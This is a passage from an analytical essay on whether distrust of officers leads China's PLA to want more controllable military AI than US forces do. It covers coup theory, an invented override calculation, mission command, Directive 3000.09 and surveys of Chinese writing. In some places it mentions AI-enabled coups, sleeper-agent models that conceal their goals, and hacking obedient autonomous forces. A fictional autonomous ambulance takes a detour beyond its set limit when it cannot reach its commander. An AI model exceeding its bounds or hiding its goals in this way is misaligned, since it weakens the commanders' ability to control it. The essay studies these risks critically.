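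Talmadge predicts fear of coups from weak political institutions and a history of conflict between soldiers and rulers. Single-party states usually have strong institutions, so she expects them to be about as safe from coups as stable democracies. She gives China's campaigns in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as cases that seem to fit this expectation. North Vietnam is even harder to reconcile with the argument about AI. A communist party controlled the North Vietnamese army, yet Talmadge places that army with those of Israel and the United States among the closest to her war-winning type, which includes decentralised command. A party army can therefore delegate a good deal if its leaders do not fear it, so party control alone does not establish the distrust of officers that the argument needs.

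Under Xi, however, China has come to look less like the single-party states Talmadge has in mind. She regards regimes in which one person dominates both the army and the state as especially exposed to coups, because a rival needs to remove only that person and perhaps his closest associates. Xi now commands the armed forces through a commission of two. The People's Republic has never had a successful military coup, but by the official account Defence Minister Lin Biao plotted against Mao in 1971, and this year the leadership accused two of its top generals of forming factions. Xi therefore seems to have more reason to fear his officers than Talmadge's general rule about single-party states implies, but this does not show that he expects a coup, since he may have had other reasons for the purges.

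A leader may fear some units more than others. *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge's earlier book, finds that such practices can vary between units of the same military. Xi could worry much more about the troops around Beijing than about units far from the capital.

### Why machines might appeal to a distrustful ruler

The rulers Talmadge describes need competent officers, but a general who chooses targets brilliantly may also want to run the country. The basic logic of the substitution thesis is that targeting software might provide the same skill without the political ambition.

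Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, briefly argues that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so letting algorithms take over some military decisions is "inherently attractive" to them. He also thinks democracies have a strong motive of their own, because AI can keep soldiers out of danger and reduce the burden of war on the population. He identifies reasons for both kinds of government to buy military AI but does not address how much control either would want over it.

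Heather Roff makes the case about autocrats in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Rulers depend on a coalition of supporters, including the people who carry out repression, and must keep them content with money and status. Autonomous weapons could let a ruler repress his population while paying fewer people. To the objection that rulers will always need institutions, and institutions need people, Roff replies that every past dictatorship depended on human enforcers, so the past cannot show what happens once a ruler no longer needs them. Her reply makes a dictatorship run by machines conceivable but does not show that one is likely.

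In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a court-martial sent him to prison. The party found other commanders who would go, but a leader who remembers the episode could see the appeal of forces that cannot refuse an order.

A reader's comment under Roff's post is more useful for the argument about China than the post itself. The commenter pointed out that robots under close human supervision would still help a ruler because they need fewer operators. The operators could work from a few central sites under digital surveillance, and a handful of armed loyalists could guard many of them if they were unarmed. The ruler would keep humans in the loop, but would choose them and watch them closely. Distrust of field officers could therefore make a government prefer remotely controlled weapons to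 autonomous ones. That would give the original argument a mechanism, though one that depends on where the controller sits rather than on whether the machine is trustworthy.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, extends Roff's point to whole armies and governments. Today even dictators need other people's cooperation, which limits what they can do, but AI that could replace soldiers and officials might be loyal to a single person. Forethought is concerned with systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, so its scenario is a poor guide to what the PLA can field now. Like Horowitz and Roff, Forethought reasons from rulers' incentives rather than from records of what autocracies have bought.

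Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who put forward the thesis about China, call the PLA's officer corps "weak and inexperienced". Lim traces both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's problem of keeping control of an army whose competence he does not fully trust. "Weak and inexperienced" describes a lack of skill, while the purges were largely about loyalty. The substitution thesis covers both doubts, and either can lead to the same purchases.

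### A worked example

A small calculation shows how distrust of officers affects demand for AI and for control over it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a ruler can give a mission either to an officer or to an AI system, and success is worth 100 points to him. The officer succeeds 80% of the time and disobeys 5% of the time. The AI system succeeds 75% of the time and misbehaves 5% of the time. Let L be the ruler's loss when the officer disobeys and M his loss when the AI misbehaves. He can add an override that catches 60% of the AI's misbehaviour, which leaves a 2% chance of harm, and the override costs 5 points in money or performance. His expected scores are:

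- Officer: 80 − 0.05 × L
- AI without an override: 75 − 0.05 × M
- AI with an override: 70 − 0.02 × M

Now compare a trusting ruler, who would lose 100 points if an officer disobeyed, with a distrustful one, who would lose 500.

| Option | Score if AI misbehaviour costs 300 | Score if AI misbehaviour costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, trusting ruler | 75 | 75 |
| Officer, distrustful ruler | 55 | 55 |
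| AI without an override, either ruler | 60 | 50 |
| AI with an override, either ruler | 64 | 60 |

The trusting ruler keeps his officer in every case. When AI misbehaviour causes a loss of 300, the distrustful ruler does better with AI than with his officer, even without an override. Adding the override would improve the AI by 4 points for either ruler, so distrust of the officer makes the ruler want AI but does not change how much the override improves it.

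When AI misbehaviour causes a loss of 500, the override raises the AI's value to the distrustful ruler from 50 points to 60. He values the officer at 55 points, so he chooses the AI only if it has the override.

In general, the override improves the AI by 0.03 × M − 5 points, where M is the loss from AI misbehaviour. The formula does not include the loss from a disobedient officer, so the override is worth having once M exceeds about 167 points, however much the ruler trusts his officers. Distrust of officers therefore raises the demand for AI, but an override on a given system becomes more valuable only if the ruler also fears what the AI might do without authority.

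Extreme distrust can even make the override less decisive. If a ruler would lose 500 points from AI misbehaviour and between 400 and 600 from a disobedient officer, he chooses AI only if it has an override. A ruler who would lose 700 points from a disobedient officer scores only 45 with the officer, so he would accept AI without an override, though he would still prefer to have one.

The trusting ruler buys no override in this example because he gives the mission to a person. A distrustful ruler who hands many missions to AI would buy many overrides and spend more on control in total. Counting overrides in the two countries' purchases could therefore make greater demand for AI look like a stronger desire for control, so the fair comparison is between similar systems.

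Doubt about officers' loyalty is equally hard to tell apart from doubt about their competence. If a ruler trusts his officers' loyalty but thinks they succeed only 60% of the time, his score with an officer is again 55, so he makes the same choices as the ruler who fears disobedience. Buying AI would therefore be weak evidence that Xi doubts his generals' loyalty.

### Would the party fear its machines?

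The argument can still work if a party army has special reasons to fear unauthorised acts by machines. The most serious reason is that someone could turn the machines against the party. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, provided other forces stayed out of the way. A plotter normally has to persuade those battalions to follow him, but with autonomous forces he would need only control of the system, which he might get by hacking. A leader who accuses his generals of forming factions therefore has reason to worry that one of them could give orders to perfectly obedient machines. If he fears a human mutiny, he should fear this too, because he would lose as much.

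The party would also need to watch the people its machines depend on, including programmers and contractors. It has established ways of checking an officer's loyalty, such as his political file and the commissar who works beside him, but nobody has an equivalent way to check software. Forethought warns that developers could build in hidden loyalties that would be hard to detect through testing, and researchers have built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that conceal their goals until they can act on them. Wortzel argues that the PLA's growing dependence on automated decisions also exposes it to enemy interference and cyberattack.

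Chinese experts also worry about accidents. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles and found that many defence specialists feared AI could cause rapid, uncontrollable escalation, according to *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, a notice from CSET, his research centre at Georgetown University. American leaders have just as much reason to fear an accidental war, so this worry raises demand for control in both countries.

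The case against a special Chinese fear of AI failure begins with Talmadge's ranking of threats. If rulers put coups ahead of almost everything else, most AI failures should worry them less than disloyalty. A drone boat that rams a fishing vessel may cause a diplomatic crisis, but it does not threaten the party's hold on power as an ambitious general might. In the example's terms, the party could lose 500 points to a disobedient officer but 100 to most malfunctioning machines, and a ruler with those fears would buy AI without the override.

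The party remembers officers who refused orders in 1989, and armies are unlikely to build that kind of disobedience into machines. *'I'm afraid I can't do that'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls weapons that could refuse orders a "non-starter" because armies want machines that act as extensions of their will. An AI system may attack the wrong target, but it will probably not refuse to attack on principle, and in this respect the party should find machines reassuring.

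American leaders may see misbehaving AI as very harmful for reasons other than distrust of officers. They answer to voters, courts and allies for civilian deaths in a way that Xi does not. If such a death counts as a loss of 500 points for an American president and 300 for a Chinese leader, the same override improves the American system by 10 points and the Chinese one by 4. Nothing in Feaver's or Talmadge's work implies that the Chinese figure should always be higher.

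Controllability should matter more to the party than to the US military for some AI systems. Armed robots stationed near Beijing, or software that passes orders from Xi to the troops, could endanger the leadership if someone misused them. The United States has much less reason to fear a coup. For an undersea sensor or a missile defence system in the South China Sea, the party has no obvious reason to value an override more than the US Navy does.

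### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the ruler must choose between an officer and a machine, but he could also use technology to watch the officer. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) argues that new monitoring technology gives American civilians a closer view of their commanders, who see their autonomy disappearing and bargain harder over the resources a president commits to a crisis. A Chinese leader might use AI in the same way. If better surveillance halved the chance of disobedience, the distrustful ruler's score with his officer would rise from 55 to 67.5, before counting the cost of the surveillance, which is higher than the score of any AI option in the table. Distrust could therefore produce a large market for AI that monitors officers and little demand for autonomous weapons, with or without overrides.

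The example also assumes that both rulers have equally good AI, which may overstate the quality of the distrustful ruler's AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma": people who fear repression change their behaviour, so their data are less informative, and AI trained on those data performs worse. The paper is about citizens, but Lim makes a similar argument about frightened officers and their reports. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit what it can gain from decision-support systems. The conditions that make a ruler want to replace his officers with AI can therefore also make the AI worse. If the AI's chance of success in the example fell from 75% to 65%, with a loss of 300 for misbehaviour, it would score 50 without an override and 54 with one.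 The distrustful ruler would then go back to his officer, who scores 55.

People and software can also differ in how many fail at once. If each of 100 officers has an independent 5% chance of disobeying, about five will disobey. If 100 drones run the same program and there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, most likely none will fail, but all 100 could fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. A ruler who cannot survive a large failure would pay more than the example suggests to guard against the second case. This applies in both Washington and Beijing, although a leader who expects to lose his freedom along with his office has more to lose.

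Rulers also share procurement decisions with their armed services. Horowitz notes that armed services tend to resist technology that threatens their most prestigious jobs, citing the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers autonomously. PLA officers have at least as much reason to resist systems meant to replace them. They could call for strict human control over AI to protect their positions, even if Xi would be content with less.

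Finally, the example assumes that whoever holds the override uses it as the ruler wishes. A local officer with a switch can stop a drone that is about to hit the wrong ship, but he can also stop an attack that the ruler ordered. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he abuses the switch. When the loss from AI misbehaviour is 300 points, the override is worth 4 points, so it stops being worthwhile if the ruler loses more than 80 from each abuse. When the loss from misbehaviour is 500, the limit is 200. The distrustful ruler in the example puts the loss from disobedience at 500, far above either limit. He would be better off with no override than with one in that officer's hands, though he might still place a high value on a switch at a headquarters he trusts.

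## What does mission command ask of an AI system?

Under mission command, an override would naturally go to the officer nearest the fight, the one a distrustful ruler would least like to have it. The fourth step of the argument is the claim that this habit of delegation weakens the American demand for controllable AI, or changes what US forces want from it. Testing that claim requires knowing what a superior needs from a subordinate before delegating, and whether a machine can provide it.

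### What a commander relies on

The US Army wrote its seven principles of mission command for people. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker assessed which of them an armed robot could meet. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), an Australian paper, repeated the assessment and reached more optimistic conclusions.

| Principle | What the superior relies on | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
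|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The subordinate can do the task | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | Confidence runs in both directions | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | The subordinate grasps the purpose and the end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | The subordinate can work from a result without a method | Yes and no | Yes |
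| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate departs from the plan only to serve the purpose | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Both will act knowing that they may fail | Yes | Yes |

Most of the improvement comes from requiring less of the machine. Hepworth and colleagues concede that it cannot understand a mission as a soldier does, and they require only a working model of the objectives and limits. They also point out that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, usually with questionnaires, and that nobody has properly defined what it means for a machine to understand. Their main illustration is a fictional mission, so the new answers describe what a machine might do one day.

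Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, doubt that present testing methods are good enough to establish the competence of agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and information. Competence otherwise looks like the easiest principle for a machine to satisfy, because an army can test it. The team extracted 240 testing practices from American, British and NATO documents and looked for the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that a test result stays valid until somebody changes the system. An agent that keeps a memory of past missions changes as it works, even if its software version does not, so a drone that an army certified in March may behave differently in June. A human subordinate changes too, but his commander works beside him and may notice. The team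 inferred these weaknesses from how the methods and the agents work, and ran no experiments.

Shared understanding is harder for an AI system to achieve. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University, and Kwon, a major general on the Army staff, argue that a soldier could state his intent to an autonomous swarm if he and the algorithm had common reference points. Officers acquire these by studying the same battles, arguing over the same maps and rehearsing together. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record its exercises as data so that machines can draw on them too. When one officer tells another to "hold the crossing", both can leave much unsaid because they went through the same schools, and the proposal shows how much of that common background machines still lack.

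The "yes" for risk acceptance seems too generous. It rests on a machine's ability to calculate risks, but in an army, accepting risk also means answering for the result. A lieutenant who acts on his own judgement may have to defend it afterwards, but a drone cannot be held accountable, so the officer who sent it keeps the whole responsibility.

### A mission order for twelve drones

Suppose an infantry company has to cross a river by a bridge before dawn, and its captain sends out twelve autonomous armed drones to protect the crossing. He could give the same job to a lieutenant in a few sentences, but for the drones, somebody has to turn those sentences into rules.

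| Part of the order | What the captain tells a lieutenant | Rule for the drones | What testers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy armour away from the bridge until we are across | No single rule captures it | Whether particular choices seem to serve it |
| Task | Stop armoured vehicles on the two northern roads | Attack only vehicles that the software identifies as armoured with at least 95% confidence, inside two mapped corridors | Error rates on recorded and live footage |
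| Limits | Stay clear of the village and keep something in reserve | No attack within 300 metres of mapped buildings; hold back four drones | Whether any drone breaks a limit in trials |
| Stopping | Break off when we are across, or when I tell you | Stop at 05:30, or on a coded signal from the captain or his deputy | Time from signal to stop, with and without jamming |
| Lost contact | Use your judgement | Start no new attack after two minutes without a link | Behaviour when testers cut the link |

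Mission command's limits and stopping conditions translate fairly well to AI systems. Engineers can place a check between the AI and the weapon that blocks any action outside the rules, however the AI arrived at it. Richard and colleagues call such checks executable constraints. They expect them to work for boundaries but not for a whole mission, because a goal stated in ordinary language is not specific enough for an engineer to prove that the AI will meet it.

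The difficulty comes from the purpose. Suppose the enemy drives unarmoured bridging trucks to a bend two kilometres upstream, outside both corridors. A good lieutenant would see that tanks could soon cross there and reach the company from behind, and would attack or at least report the trucks. Drones that follow the task rule would leave them alone. An AI designed to reason from the purpose might attack the trucks, but on another night it might attack a civilian convoy that resembled them.

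The captain might not be able to tell good initiative from a misunderstanding. Richard and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a system that reorders priorities between headquarters. Its output can be the same whether it is responding to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent. The captain can ask a lieutenant or an AI agent to explain a decision, but the agent's answer would be weak evidence. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of automated judges by up to 90%.

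Even the checkable rules need a lot of testing. If testers send the stop signal 300 times and it works every time, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 trials only about one time in twenty. This holds only if the trials are independent and the system stays the same. Memory carried from one trial to the next could violate both conditions. The army could wipe the drones' memory before each mission, but it would lose whatever they had learned about the enemy.

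Adding rules also makes the order less of a mission order. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* takes the strict view that a commander should centralise only his intent, and that anything beyond the bare minimum departs from the original Prussian concept. By that standard the captain has centralised a great deal by fixing the type of target, the corridors, the distances and the hour. He might give a lieutenant some of the same limits, but the lieutenant would know when to ask for an exception.

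Hepworth and colleagues tell a story in which an autonomous vehicle makes its own exception to an order while carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has told it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time. Dust slows it down, adding 2–3%, and it adjusts without asking. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway. He approves when he hears of it.

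The team presents this as disciplined initiative. The design is probably right for an ambulance, because a long wait could kill the patient. An armed drone with the same design would gain authority just when nobody could stop it.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons, by contrast, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the best-known requirement of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023.

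The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often take that phrase to mean this. It does not define "appropriate" either. A captain can exercise his judgement before launch by choosing the area, the kind of target and the hour at which the drones must stop. This suits mission command well, because a commander can put his judgement into the order and then not intervene while it is carried out.

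It is stricter about what happens next, requiring an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone in the ambulance's position would therefore have to stop. The controls must also make sense to a trained operator and give him a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.

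Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles attacking crewed ships. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Since 2023 the directive has required AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include governability. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets.

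In April 2026 Hepworth and colleagues still treated the 2023 directive as the usual source for the definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan argued this year against overhauling the Pentagon's definitions. But the directive is departmental policy, which the secretary can rewrite or cancel, so its protection lasts only as long as the department's leaders want it. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires him to notify Congress of changes, which is much weaker than a veto. On its face, the waiver power in the January AI strategy also covers the directive.

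### More control or less?

Mission command arguably makes governable AI more important to US forces. If a theatre headquarters held the override, engineers could sit beside the officer who used it, and a complicated display might be tolerable. The captain at the bridge has no engineers and is also commanding an infantry company, so his switch has to work within seconds and he has to understand at a glance what the drones are doing.

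Research on supervision supports this, though it does not address mission command. According to Richard and colleagues, a supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing and will do next, and the authority and time to intervene. Studies they review found that more automation usually improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was one of the best predictors of whether a person could take over successfully, and often mattered more than experience. Better training of junior leaders would therefore not fully compensate for a machine that gives them too little warning.

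War with China would probably add to the pressure. *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, a Japanese defence ministry study by Kikuchi, explains that the US Navy and Air Force adopted mission command partly because they expected China to attack their command networks. Such an attack might leave a headquarters unable to override its drones while an officer a few hundred metres from them still could. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also stresses that people must be able to take over from AI if networks fail.

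Hepworth and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They would replace "meaningful human control", a phrase from the UN debates, with "meaningful human command", in which the machine acts freely within the commander's intent and officers answer for the result through the normal chain of command. They argue that "meaningful human control" presumes machines with little autonomy and officers who micromanage them, and that it needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam.

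Mission command also gets an army used to variation. Two lieutenants given the same task will do it differently, and a sensible captain won't see that as a fault. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical planning system that gives two staffs different plans from the same information, though neither staff has made a mistake. Officers who expect subordinates to choose their own methods should find this easier to accept than those who expect everyone to follow an approved plan, and they might pay less to make the system predictable.

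Mission command saves less effort than it appears to. Captains let lieutenants vary how they reach a goal but not the goal itself, and with the bridging trucks the two were hard to tell apart. In the ambulance story, the army has trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for this kind of mission months beforehand. The vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander and reports when it nears a limit. An army that followed this model would supervise its machines less in action but spend more on testing and communications beforehand.

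For the drones at the bridge, both arguments can be right. The captain wants to leave the drones alone while they work properly and to have a reliable switch for when they do not. A PLA headquarters might want frequent reports and a switch of its own. This supports the claim that mission command changes the American demand for control, but gives little support to the claim that mission command weakens that demand, because the money saved on supervision seems to go to other kinds of control.

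### Trust and how to measure it

Hepworth and colleagues report a study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the robots (a "centaur") than in one where a machine directed the humans (a "minotaur"). This fits American command doctrine. But cadets have not yet commanded units, and their preference for being in charge does not show how much speed or range they would give up for a reliable switch.

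Working officers have also written about the problem, and Air University's *Mission Command*, a list of papers from its schools, summarises thirteen on AI and delegation. In a 2021 paper, Captain Nathanial Catt defines trust as the belief that a system will help achieve the commander's intent when there is risk. He warns against both relying on a bad system and neglecting a good one, and recommends AI that can explain its conclusions. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Taylor makes a similar case in 2025, and wants soldiers to learn about trust in machines before they use them. The list collects papers relevant to a question from the Army, so it shows which worries are current among officers but not how many officers share them.

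Trust is hard to measure. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, suggest tracking how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations. Richard and colleagues would regard a very high figure as a warning, since a commander who approves nearly everything has in effect handed over the decision. They want testers to record rejections and the reasons for them. An officer who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may have an excellent system, or he may have stopped checking. Planting a few bad recommendations and counting how many he catches would help show which is true.

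### Generals who can see everything

Several officers on Air University's list think AI threatens mission command. Captain Stephanie Albanese argues that if senior commanders have the same live information as their forward units, they may see less need to delegate. Major Salvatore Corrado adds that subordinates become less inclined to decide for themselves when superiors keep stepping in because of what they see on a data feed. Captain Esther Yoon argues that networks built around one operations centre spread responsibility across large staffs and make individuals afraid to take risks.

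Others on the list are more hopeful. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald thinks a shared picture of the battle can let subordinates act more independently, because they know what everyone else is doing. Captain Elizabeth McLamb agrees that AI can strengthen initiative, but only if senior commanders explicitly delegate authority and resist the temptation to use the network to centralize control. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) describes the same temptation and cites experts who think AI does more good when junior leaders use it.

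Matei, a professor at Purdue University, and Reed, an Army intelligence warrant officer, propose a design meant to remove the temptation. In *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, they argue that mission command depends on a deliberate imbalance, in which detailed information goes up and short guidance comes down. AI would sort the incoming data and reduce it to what each commander needs. In their example, a battalion commander who would otherwise receive 40 reports about collapsed bridges gets one message with the news that his supply route is gone and a recommended alternative.

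As evidence for such aids, Matei and Reed cite trials in a simulation at West Point, where AI cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. This shows a gain in speed, but not that anyone in the simulation had more freedom. They recognise the dangers of micromanagement and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but their design depends on whoever sets the filter. A lieutenant who receives only what the software selects knows less than his headquarters, and the same arrangement would suit a general who wanted to direct every platoon.

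Smaller headquarters might help preserve mission command. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) argues that oversized staffs put mission command at risk and suggests that AI agents could take over their routine work. Generals with smaller staffs have fewer people to interfere on their behalf, but AI might let those staffs direct many more units than before.

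The strongest reply to the pessimists is RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which advises US forces to use AI in ways that rely on mission command, mass, deception and resistance to cyberattack. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* summarises the reasoning. Command is limited by a shortage of information, which more computing power does not fix. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI would make both more capable without removing that difference. Burdette et al. therefore expect advanced AI to produce neither a single brilliant machine general nor swarms that answer to nobody. AI could even make the battlefield harder to read, since it can also run decoys and fake radio traffic on a large scale.

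If they are right, Albanese's premise that everyone will have the same information is wrong, at least against a capable enemy. However, although the RAND argument shows that an army would fight better if its generals delegated, generals with a video feed already interfere when they shouldn't. Decoys would not necessarily stop them, since a deceived general may still think he sees everything. If American commanders interfere in this way, the switch for the drones at the bridge could end up at a division or theatre headquarters, much as it might in the PLA, and the two countries' demands would differ less.

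## What do Chinese military writers say about control of AI?

Generals in both the American and Chinese militaries may want to keep control of armed drones at their own headquarters, but their reasons might differ. If the PLA wants controllable AI because the party distrusts its officers, some sign of that motive should appear in what Chinese officers and defence researchers write, alongside the worries about accidents and enemy hacking that any army would have.

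Three studies have examined this writing on a large scale. Lim counted phrases in *PLA Daily*. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) covers academic and technical articles on AI, weapons and deterrence. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026), covers more recent journals and news.

| | Lim | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues |
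|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2018 to June 2026 | 2020 to 2022 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
| Material | Over 145,000 newspaper articles, about 57,000 of them on AI, command or party control | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on obstacles to military AI | Over 100 articles from 16 journals and the news media, plus officers' public statements |
| Method | Keyword counts | One researcher read every article | Reading, sometimes of abstracts only |
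| Writers | Anyone the CMC's newspaper publishes | PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 | PLA officers, engineers and academics |
| Main weakness | Counts formulas, not arguments | Search terms favour nuclear weapons and escalation | Mostly engineering journals |

### The commander in *PLA Daily*

Lim searched the full text of the articles for language such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility", and counted any article containing it as affirming the commander's authority over AI. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Because he did not label the articles one by one, these figures show how often the newspaper's writers frame the issue this way.

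Much of the increase reflects growth in the number of articles that mention AI, unmanned systems or intelligentization (the PLA's name for the stage of modernization built on AI), which rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. The share affirming the commander's authority rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI specifically to command roughly tripled, and affirmations barely grew as a proportion of those. The figures support Lim's argument that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message about human command, but they are not evidence that the PLA has become more anxious about AI.

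Chinese military writers take several positions on control of AI that an American officer could share. They describe AI as an assistant that processes information and screens options for a commander. One writer, in a 2018 article, calls the human the "leading factor" in war. Another argued in 2025 that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Writers also accept that a commander may give a machine some autonomy within limits, provided he can step in.

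References to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber references to party leadership and political control by well over 20 to one. If that ratio applied evenly to the 153 articles of 2025, only about seven would base their case on the party. This counts against the usual argument that the Chinese military wants controllable AI because the party needs control. *PLA Daily* constantly publishes articles about loyalty to the party, so its writers could have insisted without risk that AI must never escape the party's command, but they mostly based their case on military command instead.

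They also gave the final decision to the commander. Under the PLA's system of shared command, a writer worried about party control of AI could be expected to demand that the party committee or the commissar approve what a machine may do, but Lim reports no such demand. This is also a problem for the "differently" version of the claim, which predicts that the two armies would give the override to different people.

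But the ratio of 20 to one probably overstates the point. "Commander" and "battlefield" are ordinary words in a military newspaper, and an article affirming the commander's authority would almost have to mention a commander, so nearly every article in the count would contain some operational language. Lim does not compare these articles with others about command that have nothing to do with AI. If those also favoured operational language by 20 to one, the ratio would only show how *PLA Daily* writes about fighting. He also counted only Chinese articles, so he cannot show which country wants control more. American officers write about human judgement and AI often enough to fill Air University's reading list.

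Lim himself warns against reading too much into the ratio. Professional responsibility and party control overlap in the PLA, so an argument in operational language can serve political ends. Defending the commander's prerogatives also protects the standing of the officer corps against both algorithms and political actors.

If that is what the writers are doing, the original argument is wrong about the motive, because the demand for human control would come from the officers the party distrusts, who want to keep their jobs. But nothing appears in the CMC's newspaper without authorisation, and it is hard to see why the paper would have printed this message for more than eight years if Xi objected to it. He may find it useful to reassure officers about their jobs while he buys systems that take over some of their work.

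### Journal articles from 2020 to 2022

Newspaper editors choose what soldiers should hear, while specialists write journal articles mostly for each other and have more reason to discuss what does not work. Bresnick took his articles from China's main academic database and stopped at the end of 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so his study records what Chinese specialists thought about drones, missile guidance and image recognition before chatbots changed the discussion.

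He focused on the 59 articles that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Writers with other or unknown affiliations wrote the remaining 11.

These writers did not trust the AI of the time. Many complained that nobody could explain its decisions, which would make commanders reluctant to accept its recommendations. They feared that it would fail in conditions it had not been trained for, kill civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by accident. They also expected soldiers who distrusted a system to use it badly or not at all.

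Bresnick sorts examples of these worries under six headings. Of the 20 examples, eight are about explainability and only two about controllability. One is that the military needs to restrict AI because control over it is uncertain. The other is that humans may not be able to control AI completely, which could endanger society. Elsewhere he reports a fear that losing control could lead to escalation and wider instability.

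This evidence comes from three articles. Du Jin wrote about crimes involving AI weapons, Zhang Guyue about the law of war, and Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun about the effect of military AI on security. In Bresnick's summaries, none expresses a fear that the party might lose control of its army. The closest concern is danger to society, since the party regards social stability as its own business, but that danger comes from a machine that escapes everyone's control. Du Jin's interest in crime suggests a concern with people who misuse weapons, which is a different problem from disloyal generals.

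The articles on cybersecurity do not discuss disloyal insiders, though the topic would fit naturally there. Some writers worry that an attacker could corrupt training data or even take over a system, but they have a foreign adversary in mind.

The choice of search terms explains part of this pattern. Bresnick looked for articles that combined AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability". A search like this will find authors who worry about nuclear war. None of the terms concerned command or political loyalty, so the study is stronger evidence that Chinese specialists fear escalation than that they are indifferent to party control.

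Translation adds some uncertainty. Bresnick notes that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a call for AI that is 安全 might refer to accidents, to enemy hackers or to both. Only the context can settle which, and short official phrases may provide very little.

Chinese military writers disagree about what to do when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. An army can either let the drone do more by itself or try to build a link that survives. An army whose first concern was central control should strongly prefer the better link. Bresnick found some authors who wanted more autonomy and others who wanted better networks, including some decentralised ones. Engineers who write for journals do not set PLA policy, but these engineers evidently did not think that party control had already decided the question.

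Bresnick concludes that these doubts largely match the Pentagon's own, although he did not compare the two countries systematically. His conclusion contradicts the idea, which he found in some American discussions, that China would use unreliable AI without hesitation, but it does not support the idea that China is more cautious than the United States.

ChatGPT-like software has prompted similar worries. In *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限*, 孙, 李 and colleagues (2024) at the Academy of Military Sciences expected its use in command and control to greatly improve the information available to commanders, but warned that the limits of what it provides could have "catastrophic consequences". The danger they describe is bad information, which would worry any headquarters.

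### Recent writing on kill chains

Wang and colleagues found that by 2024 most of the PLA's published research concerned ways to find, track and strike targets faster, with logistics some way behind. During their research period, *PLA Daily* carried one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains, some by officers in operational units.

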